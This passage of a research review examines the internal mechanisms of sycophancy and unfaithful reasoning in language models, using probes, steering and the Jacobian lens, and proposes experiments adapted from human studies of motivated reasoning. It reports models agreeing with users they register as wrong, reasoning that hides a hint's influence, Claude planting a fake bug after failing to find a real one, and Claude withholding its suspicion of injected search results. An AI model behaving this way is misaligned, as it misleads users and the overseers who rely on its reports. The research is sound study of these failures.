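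In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The two conditions diverged at around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer moved ahead if the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt did contain one, the user's answer moved ahead instead, and the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer. "Overridden" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests that the correct answer led first and then lost.

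However, the logit lens detects information only in the form the model uses to produce its output. As with the readout directions in Park's experiment, the correct answer could be encoded in a direction that doesn't contribute to that output. The lack of a strong preference is good evidence that Llama wasn't about to give the correct answer, but weak evidence that the model hadn't encoded it. A probe trained to find the correct answer would be a better test of whether it was encoded.

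The researchers also swapped activations between the two conditions. Putting activations from the plain prompt into a run with the user's opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where activations already nearly determine the answer. A swap near layer 19 would reveal more about how the user's opinion takes effect.

Whether a user claimed to be a beginner or a professor hardly changed how often the models agreed. The average activations for different levels of expertise were close together in the late layers, which suggests only that expertise wasn't a large part of the activity there. Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that models don't encode a user's expertise. The model receives different words for a beginner and a professor, and a trained probe might well separate the two.

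### A signal that the user is wrong

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do register a user's error. He studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, focusing on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each model, he found the heads whose output changed most between prompts where the user was right and prompts where the user was wrong. He then did the same for true and false statements presented without a user's opinion.

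The two rankings overlapped heavily, with a median overlap of 67% across the twelve models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, although the questions were different. Probes trained on the prompts with users also distinguished true from false statements, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in the smallest. So in most of these models, activations seem to signal that a statement is false whether or not a user has endorsed it.

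Pandey also tested what the signal does by switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads therefore seem to help the model resist mistaken users. This is causal evidence about how the model uses the signal, which the brain studies can't provide. Because accuracy didn't fall, the model can probably judge statements without these heads, and they probably help it apply those judgements when a user disagrees.

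In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% both before and after Pandey switched the heads off. If half the statements were true, guessing would also give 50%, so this result is no evidence that the model could still judge whether statements were true.

Pandey concludes that models "register the error and agree anyway", but he compares cases where the user was right with cases where the user was wrong, without separating out those where the model went on to agree. Suppose Gemma agrees with 28 of 100 mistaken users, and the error signal is missing in those 28 cases but at full strength in the other 72. The average signal would still be 72% of full strength, which researchers would easily detect. To support his conclusion, Pandey would need to show that the signal remains when the model agrees with a mistaken user.

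Evidence from training supports Pandey better. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed with mistaken users in 3.5% of cases, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same base model. Yet the two kinds of prompt shared 51 of the top 72 heads in Llama 3.3, compared with 57 in Llama 3.1. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B to agree less, which reduced its sycophancy from 28% to 2%, but the AUC of a probe transferred from one kind of prompt to the other changed by less than 0.03. If training can change agreement this much while barely changing the signal, failing to detect errors can't be the main cause of these models' sycophancy.

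Other studies give less support for a shared signal. According to Pandey, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found only limited overlap between the sycophancy and truth directions in a smaller model. Pandey thinks the results are compatible because the same attention heads can write information in different directions.

The signal also seems to depend on the question having a correct answer. Pandey found that when models agreed with opinions that had no correct answer, many of the same heads were involved but wrote in a direction nearly unrelated to the one for factual errors. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that factual and opinion sycophancy were more unified in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe for factual errors may therefore fail on political questions, which often mix facts and values.

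Wang's and Pandey's results can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. A probe could still detect that Sydney is the wrong answer for Australia's capital even if Canberra doesn't become the model's preferred output.

### The sentence at which a model gives in

Wang's models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work out an answer in writing. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote conversations in which a user described a personal connection to a topic, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that each model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

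In one conversation, a tsunami had destroyed the village where the user's grandmother lived. The user asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested the answer was tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer. The log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities fell from +5.4 to −2.4, or from odds of about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it.

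In this case, a strong preference for the correct answer formed and then disappeared, unlike in Wang's averages. The written reasoning may explain the difference, but this is a single example, and the preference may never form on harder questions.

Duszenko calls such a sentence a sycophantic anchor. To find these anchors, he let the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 80% of the first set and 20% of the second reached the correct answer, the sentence reduced accuracy by 60 percentage points. His usual threshold for an anchor was 50 points. In the Llama-based model, 87% of sycophantic responses contained at least one anchor. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint instead adds a subtle bias that builds up over the reasoning. A 50-point threshold would miss a response in which ten sentences each reduced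 accuracy by 6 points.

Linear probes applied at the end of the prompt detected upcoming anchors with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. At the anchor itself, accuracy was 73% to 78%. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it.

The two studies' numbers are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Mirtaheri and Belkin emphasise that they could detect motivated reasoning before it began, which seems to contradict Duszenko's conclusion. If a probe's scores follow normal curves of equal width for the two classes, an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61% to 74%. In both studies, the prompt already contains a moderate amount of information about what the model will do. Duszenko's results also suggest that the reasoning adds more, although the probe at the anchor can use words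 the model has just written.

To check how much those words could explain, he trained a classifier on the text alone:

| Model | Probe on activations | Classifier on words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-based, 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-based, 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon, 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

These figures include sentences with smaller effects, down to 20 points. The probe was clearly better in only one model. In the Qwen models it gained a lead of 3 to 5 points when Duszenko used only the strongest anchors. He suggests that Falcon, which combines a transformer with another architecture, carries the signal in parts he didn't probe. That is possible, but he didn't test it. The other models' results are a good reason to compare every probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples before concluding that activations contain something the text doesn't.

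Duszenko proposes that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress its knowledge of the correct answer. He trained some probes to recognise anchors and others to predict how strongly the model currently favoured the correct answer. Neither kind can establish suppression, because neither shows whether the model still encodes the correct answer once it favours another. Researchers could test whether it does by training a probe to identify the correct option on prompts without pressure, then applying it to the sentences after an anchor.

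### Detecting a hint and getting a model to mention it

Hints produce misleading reasoning artificially, so a probe trained on them might not detect misleading reasoning that arises in other ways. Angdembay and colleagues tested this against their human annotations. Probes trained on reasoning that followed an unmentioned hint also detected some of the reasoning that annotators had judged unfaithful, but this depended on the model and the source of the questions. Probes trained on models that had followed an instruction to answer first and justify afterwards didn't transfer at all. Hints therefore seem to produce reasoning that is closer to naturally occurring unfaithful reasoning than instructions do.

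No single signal of unfaithfulness appeared across models and types of answer. Linear probes could separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B when the answer was wrong, and in Qwen-2.5-7B when it was right. Angdembay and colleagues claim only that information about faithfulness is decodable.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make three models acknowledge cues that had affected their answers. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes. Steering reliably increased acknowledgement only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where the effect carried over to other types of cue and other sets of questions.

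They also considered whether steering might make the cue more salient and so increase the models' reliance on it, but found no evidence of this. The models used the cue about as often as before but were less likely to hide it, so a model that has become more open about a cue may still be following it just as often.

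## Adapting the human designs to language models

The experiments on hints and mistaken users came mostly from research on whether models explain themselves accurately, and drew little on human studies of motivated reasoning. Several of the human designs would work on a language model, and some would work better than they do on people. Others rely on features of the brain that have no known equivalent in a model.

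### Contrasts, political footage and base rates

The contrasts that Westen's and Kaplan's groups used are the hardest to adapt. Both groups could interpret activity in the insula only because earlier research had linked that region with distress or uncertainty, and the inference was still weak. Language models have no known counterpart of the insula, so researchers have no comparable findings to help them interpret a model's activations.

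"More active" also means little in a model, because every layer runs on every token, whatever the text is about. Researchers could measure the length of the activation vector instead, but the vector's effect on the answer depends heavily on its direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5 and could have opposite effects on the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example of how the share of variance in part of a representation can be a misleading guide to its effect on a model's answers. They split Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of concepts, such as particular sports, into two parts, one of which held only 6% or 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Replacing the small part with that of another sport put the new sport among the model's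 five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the large part did so in only 5%, although the researchers scaled both changes to the same size.

Intersubject correlation is easier to copy. Researchers could give one model two political personas, run it on the same debate transcript under each, and correlate the two runs' activations across tokens. But each persona's description stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it while processing later tokens, so the activations would probably diverge even if the model interpreted the debate the same way under both personas.

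A language-model version of Katabi's study of Israeli viewers would avoid one ambiguity, though, which is that activity in a person's early visual areas can reflect feedback from later regions. In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It returns to the lower layers only when the model generates a token that is fed back in as input. So if two personas differ in an early layer while the model is reading, a judgement in a late layer can't be the cause.

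The belief-update task needs more changes, because events such as burglary can't happen to a model. Researchers could ask about an invented person and put everything relevant in the prompt, including the average risk and the reliability of its source. They could then calculate the rational update exactly, which would avoid much of the dispute between Sharot's and Shah's groups. The memory test would lose its purpose, since the model can reread the average risk in the prompt.

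### When following a hint is sensible

A hint such as the expert's opinion in Mirtaheri and Belkin's prompts is evidence about the answer, so a model should often follow it when accuracy is the only goal. Leong's bets were designed to avoid this flaw.

Suppose a model gives option A a 40% probability and gives B, C and D 20% each. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B is now

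$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.067} = 75\%$$

The model should switch from A to B, even if the expert were correct only slightly more than 40% of the time. But the experiment would label the switch "motivated".

A tag that marks B as the correct choice may be better evidence than an expert's opinion, because it looks like part of an answer key. The hints in these experiments pointed to every option in turn, so on four-option questions they were right only a quarter of the time, but a model given a single prompt has no information about that accuracy.

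The studies are still good evidence about explanations, since a chain of thought that omits the expert's influence misleads the reader even if that influence was reasonable. They are weaker evidence that a model reasons towards an answer for some purpose other than accuracy.

The cue that Park and colleagues showed people was also evidence, but they avoided the problem by measuring how much weight people gave each later disc, which even a reliable cue shouldn't change. Researchers could treat hints the same way, by giving a model separate pieces of evidence after the hint and measuring how much weight it gives each one.

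### A stake that says nothing about the truth

The other solution is to replace the hint with something that makes one answer welcome without making it more likely. Suppose a model has to decide from witnesses' reports whether a ferry left from the north pier or the south pier. The prompt adds that a donor picked the north pier by tossing a coin and promised a hospital a large sum if the ferry left from there. It also states that the model's answer won't affect the donation and that nobody at the hospital will read it.

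As in Leong's experiment, the stake depends on the truth and not on the model's answer, so the model can't help the hospital by answering "north". Because of the coin toss, the promise is not evidence about the ferry.

The word "north" could still prime the model. Leong's competition condition controlled for this by making people hope that the bet they had just read was wrong. Researchers could do the same here with a second version, in which the hospital will *lose* the money if the ferry left from the north pier. Priming should push the model towards "north" in both versions, while a bias towards good outcomes should push it towards "north" in the first and away from it in the second. Researchers should also write both versions for the south pier, in case the model is more likely to produce one of the words whatever the outcome.

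A model might instead answer "north" because it infers that the user hopes to hear it. Changing who benefits would help test this. If answers follow the user's interests but not a stranger's, sycophancy is the more likely explanation.

For the neutral condition, mentioning a donation that the hospital receives regardless of where the ferry left from would be a better control than telling the model to ignore the donation. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy out a sentence while ignoring an unrelated concept. The concept appeared in the models' activations less often than when they were told to think about it, but more often than when the prompt gave neither instruction.

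If none of these stakes changes the answers, the model may be free of the bias, or it may have no preference about the outcomes. Researchers could then create a stake through training. They would use Howe and Carroll's method to reward copies of a model for opposite answers, then give those copies the same passages. This version would lose the main advantage of Leong's bets, because the reward would depend on the answer.

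### Twelve reports and a donation

The proposed design below combines Leong's bets with the test of encoding and readout from Park's group. All its numbers are invented.

A passage contains twelve witness reports. In *k* of them the witness says that the ferry left from the north pier, and in the rest the south pier. The prompt says that the witnesses are independent and that each is right 60% of the time. For an ideal reasoner with no initial preference, each northern report adds about 0.4 to the log-odds of "north", since ln(0.6/0.4) is 0.405, and each southern report subtracts the same amount:

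$$L = \ln\frac{P(\text{north})}{P(\text{south})} = 0.4k - 0.4(12-k) = 0.8(k-6)$$

If three of the twelve reports favour the north pier, *L* is −2.4 and the probability of "north" is 8%.

Researchers train a probe on passages without a stake to predict *k* from the residual stream just before the answer. They then apply it to new passages with a stake and compare the model's log-odds with both the true count and the decoded count.

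Suppose the hospital gains if the ferry left from the north pier, and the model now gives "north" a 35% probability when *k* is 3. At least three different faults could produce this answer:

| | No stake | Half the southern reports not encoded | Southern reports encoded but given half weight | Constant push towards "north" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "north" when *k* is 3 | 8% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
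| Average decoded count when *k* is 3 | 3 | 5.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Slope of log-odds on true count | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Slope of log-odds on decoded count | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the model fails to encode half the southern reports, it encodes three reports for the north pier and about 4.5 for the south. The evidence then looks nearly even, so the log-odds rise to −0.6 and the probe returns 5.25. The model still uses the reports it has encoded in the usual way, so the slope on the decoded count stays at 0.8.

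If the fault is in readout, the probe still returns 3, but each southern report now subtracts only 0.2. The log-odds are again −0.6, and the slope on the decoded count falls to 0.6.

A constant push adds 1.8 to the log-odds regardless of what the reports contain. It resembles the shifted starting point in the drift-diffusion model, and it can occur even if the language model weighs every report fairly.

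These interpretations could be wrong if a stake changes the format in which the model encodes the count, because the original probe could then misread information that is intact. Researchers should therefore train a second probe on passages with stakes. If it recovers the count as well as the first probe did without a stake, the model has not lost the information. The second probe couldn't do this if the model had dropped half the southern reports at random.

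With exactly twelve reports, a constant push also looks the same as a particular unfair weighting. If each northern report counts for 0.55 and each southern one for 0.25, the log-odds match those from the constant push at every value of *k*, including −0.6 when *k* is 3. Including witnesses who didn't see the ferry would distinguish the two. With three reports on each side and six witnesses who saw nothing, the constant push gives log-odds of 1.8 and the unfair weighting gives 0.9.

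A stake placed after the passage can't change the activations on the reports, which come earlier. Any loss of information from the reports would have to occur when later tokens retrieve it. If a stake biased answers only when it came before the passage, the result would resemble Tetlock's finding about early and late warnings.

### Experiments that come close

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ran something similar without the stakes. They gave nine open models evidence about a coin, either as a record of individual tosses or as a summary of how many were heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how much the old evidence was worth to the model:

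$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here *m* is the number of new tosses, *a* is how strongly the model's estimate still follows the old evidence, and *S* is how strongly it follows the new. If *a* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.2 after sixteen new tosses, the model gives the old evidence as much weight as 64 tosses.

An ideal reasoner would give 64 tosses the weight of 64 tosses, whether they were presented as a record or as a summary. The nine models gave them the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. So researchers who adapt the belief-update task should present good and bad news in the same form. If the good news came as a summary and the bad news as a record, a model could look optimistic or pessimistic without having any motive.

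A stake also can't reduce the influence of evidence that the model barely uses. When Li and colleagues asked three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the models' estimates hardly followed the record of 64. The slopes were 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32, where 1 would mean following it fully. For questions about the next toss, the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.66. Anyone running the ferry design should therefore try several questions without a stake first.

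Written reasoning largely solved the problem. Three models that reasoned before answering wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. In their answers, 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67. The models followed the written total even when they had miscounted. In the ferry design, a bias might therefore appear in the text as a miscount in favour of the hospital, and researchers could compare the written count with the count in the activations.

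A stake might well produce a constant push. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. They also steered its activations towards the persona. They could predict how often its next answer would fit the persona from

$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

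where *m* is the strength of steering, *N* is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with behaviour they hadn't used in the fitting. Steering added the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the model had seen, which the researchers interpret as a change in its prior.

If a stake acts like steering, it will shift the model's answers without changing how much weight the model gives any report. But all the examples in this study favoured the persona, so the study doesn't show whether steering changes how a model treats evidence against the persona. Each further example also had less effect than the one before, so the log-odds in the ferry design may not rise linearly with *k*.

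### Changing what the model has encoded

Researchers can give a model the same passage twice and change only the stake, and practice can't affect the second run. They can also repeat a run almost exactly by turning off random sampling. But ten thousand runs of one model are more like ten thousand trials with one person than like ten thousand people, so researchers still need to check that a result holds across different models and passages.

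A probe can also use thousands of activations at once, which avoids the averaging that Park and colleagues relied on, but it must be trained on enough passages that it doesn't memorise them.

A bigger advantage is that researchers can change an activation and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to calculate the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They found that these directions often carry steps of reasoning that the model never writes down.

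For example, they asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model has to identify a spider before it can answer 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers exchanged the spider and ant parts of the activation, Claude's answer changed to 6. If an activation extends 5 units along the spider direction and 1 along the ant direction, the exchange makes it extend 1 unit along the spider direction and 5 along the ant direction, and doesn't change anything at right angles to both directions.

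Across 50 questions of this kind, the exchange made the new answer the most probable in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The spider direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to have used the animal to find the number.

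The same method could distinguish an encoding fault from a readout fault in the ferry design. If the fault is in encoding and the stake has raised the decoded count from 3 to, say, 5.25, writing 3 back into the activations should return the probability of "north" to 8%. If the fault is in readout, the count is already 3, so rewriting it should have no effect. Researchers could then change the count from 3 to 9, which should raise the log-odds of "north" by 4.8 without a stake, but by only 3.6 if the model gives southern reports half weight.

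Information added directly to a model's activations, however, may not behave like information the model has read. Li and colleagues took the difference between the activations for coin-toss records with 75% heads and 25% heads, and added it to the activations of two models with 8 billion parameters. The models' predictions shifted as intended, but after sixteen new tosses at most 12% of the shift remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. An irrelevant passage of the same length didn't remove the shift. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the shift lasted about as well as one produced by a real record.

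Li and colleagues suggest that models recalculate their answers by rereading the evidence. A model could therefore recalculate from the twelve reports instead of using the count that researchers had written in, so a failed intervention wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the count. Holding the new count in place at every later token would help prevent this.

### Information that nothing uses

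Ritchie and colleagues warned that a decoder can find information that the rest of the brain ignores. Researchers can demonstrate this in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in languages such as Spanish and set it various tasks. They could read the name of the language from the activations about equally often in every task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model reported that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when they asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Decoding alone would not have shown this difference between the tasks.

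A probe can point mostly in directions that hardly affect a model's answers, even when the model uses the information the probe detects. The same researchers built probes for the unspoken step in two-step questions. A component with about 10% to 15% of a probe's variance changed the answer in 61% of trials. The rest of the probe changed it in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from recreating the first component.

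A flexible probe may also calculate the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which researchers train the same kind of probe to predict labels assigned to words at random. For the ferry design, they could randomly assign each witness's name to "north" or "south" and train a probe to count the northern names. If it succeeded, the original probe might also be counting the witnesses itself.

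Testing on new passages isn't always enough either. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes for truth could fail on negated versions of the kinds of statement they were trained on. The ferry passages should therefore include reports that the ferry did *not* leave from the south pier. A probe that only counted the word "south" would get these wrong.

Decoding is still useful for testing for an encoding loss, because researchers only need to know whether the count is present, not whether the model uses it. A test of readout must show that the model uses the count, and the slope on the decoded count is only a correlation until someone shows that changing the count changes the answer to match. Li and colleagues say another of their 2026 papers separates what remains decodable from what still affects a model's decisions.

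### Layers, tokens and feelings

Researchers sometimes treat a model's layers as a substitute for time, and the order in which results appear across the layers can be informative. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's readings first, 42 about eight layers later (with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100), and 49 only near the end.

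But a model also processes tokens in order, and each token passes through every layer. An early layer at the fourth witness's report can use what earlier layers computed at the third report, but not what late layers computed there. "Later" can therefore mean a higher layer or a later token, and researchers who claim that a stake affects evidence late in processing have to specify which they mean.

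Reaction times have no good equivalent in language models. Leong's group used them to separate a shifted starting point from a shifted drift rate. A model that answers in a single word runs the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. The length of a chain of thought is a poor substitute, since a model may write more for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The ferry design would have to use the slopes and the constant push to tell the two shifts apart.

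Gaze has a closer counterpart in a transformer's attention, which determines how much each token retrieves from earlier ones. Wolf's group argued that people see what they hope for partly because of where they look. Researchers could check whether a stake makes later tokens retrieve less from the southern reports, which would be like looking away from unwelcome evidence.

Models have no equivalent of the pupil size or skin conductance that researchers use to measure arousal in people. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to plant a fake one. The lens showed the word "panic" as the model made that decision. Concluding that the model felt panic would be another reverse inference. The lens identifies words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, and a novelist describing a frightened character also has such words ready. The ferry design could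 show that a stake biases a model's answers, but not that the model found any of the reports upsetting.

### What a model can report and what it only uses

Gur and Sackeim's account of self-deception requires a belief that affects someone's behaviour but that they can't report. To look for this in a model, researchers need to separate the information it can report from the information it uses but can't report. The Jacobian lens offers one way to do this, because it picks out information in a form the model can usually report.

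Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace described by a theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become aware of information when the brain makes it widely available to different processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory, are among the contributors to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

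One of their experiments shows a model using information that isn't in the J-space. Claude continued passages whose lines were all about the same width, and it broke its own lines at the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. The same replacement then changed its answer to 65.

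This isn't self-deception, because a question was enough to bring the number into the J-space, and no motive kept it out. But the experiment could be adapted. Suppose only three of the twelve witnesses favour the north pier, but with the hospital's donation at stake, the model says that most of them do. The researchers could then look for the true count in the J-space and give the model a related task, such as deciding which pier's office to phone about a bag left on the ferry:

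| | True count in the J-space when asked | Which office the model phones |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden belief | No | South |
| Knowingly false report | Yes | South |
| Evidence lost | No | North |

Gur and Sackeim's criteria also require the stake to be the reason the count is left out, so reversing the stake should bring the count back.

Some of Claude's behaviour looks more like withholding than self-deception. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. The words "fake" and "injection" appeared in the J-space, but the reply didn't mention the results, even though the model could probably have reported its suspicion.

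The lens reads single words, so it could show "three" and "north" without showing that three witnesses said north. Its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. A count missing from the J-space might therefore still be reportable, and researchers would have to ask the model for it in several ways before concluding otherwise.

The lens also averages over ordinary texts, so it shows whether information is in a form that the model can usually report, but not whether the model can report it when a donation is at stake. If the stake blocked the report at a later step, the count would remain in the J-space, and the result would look the same as a knowingly false answer.
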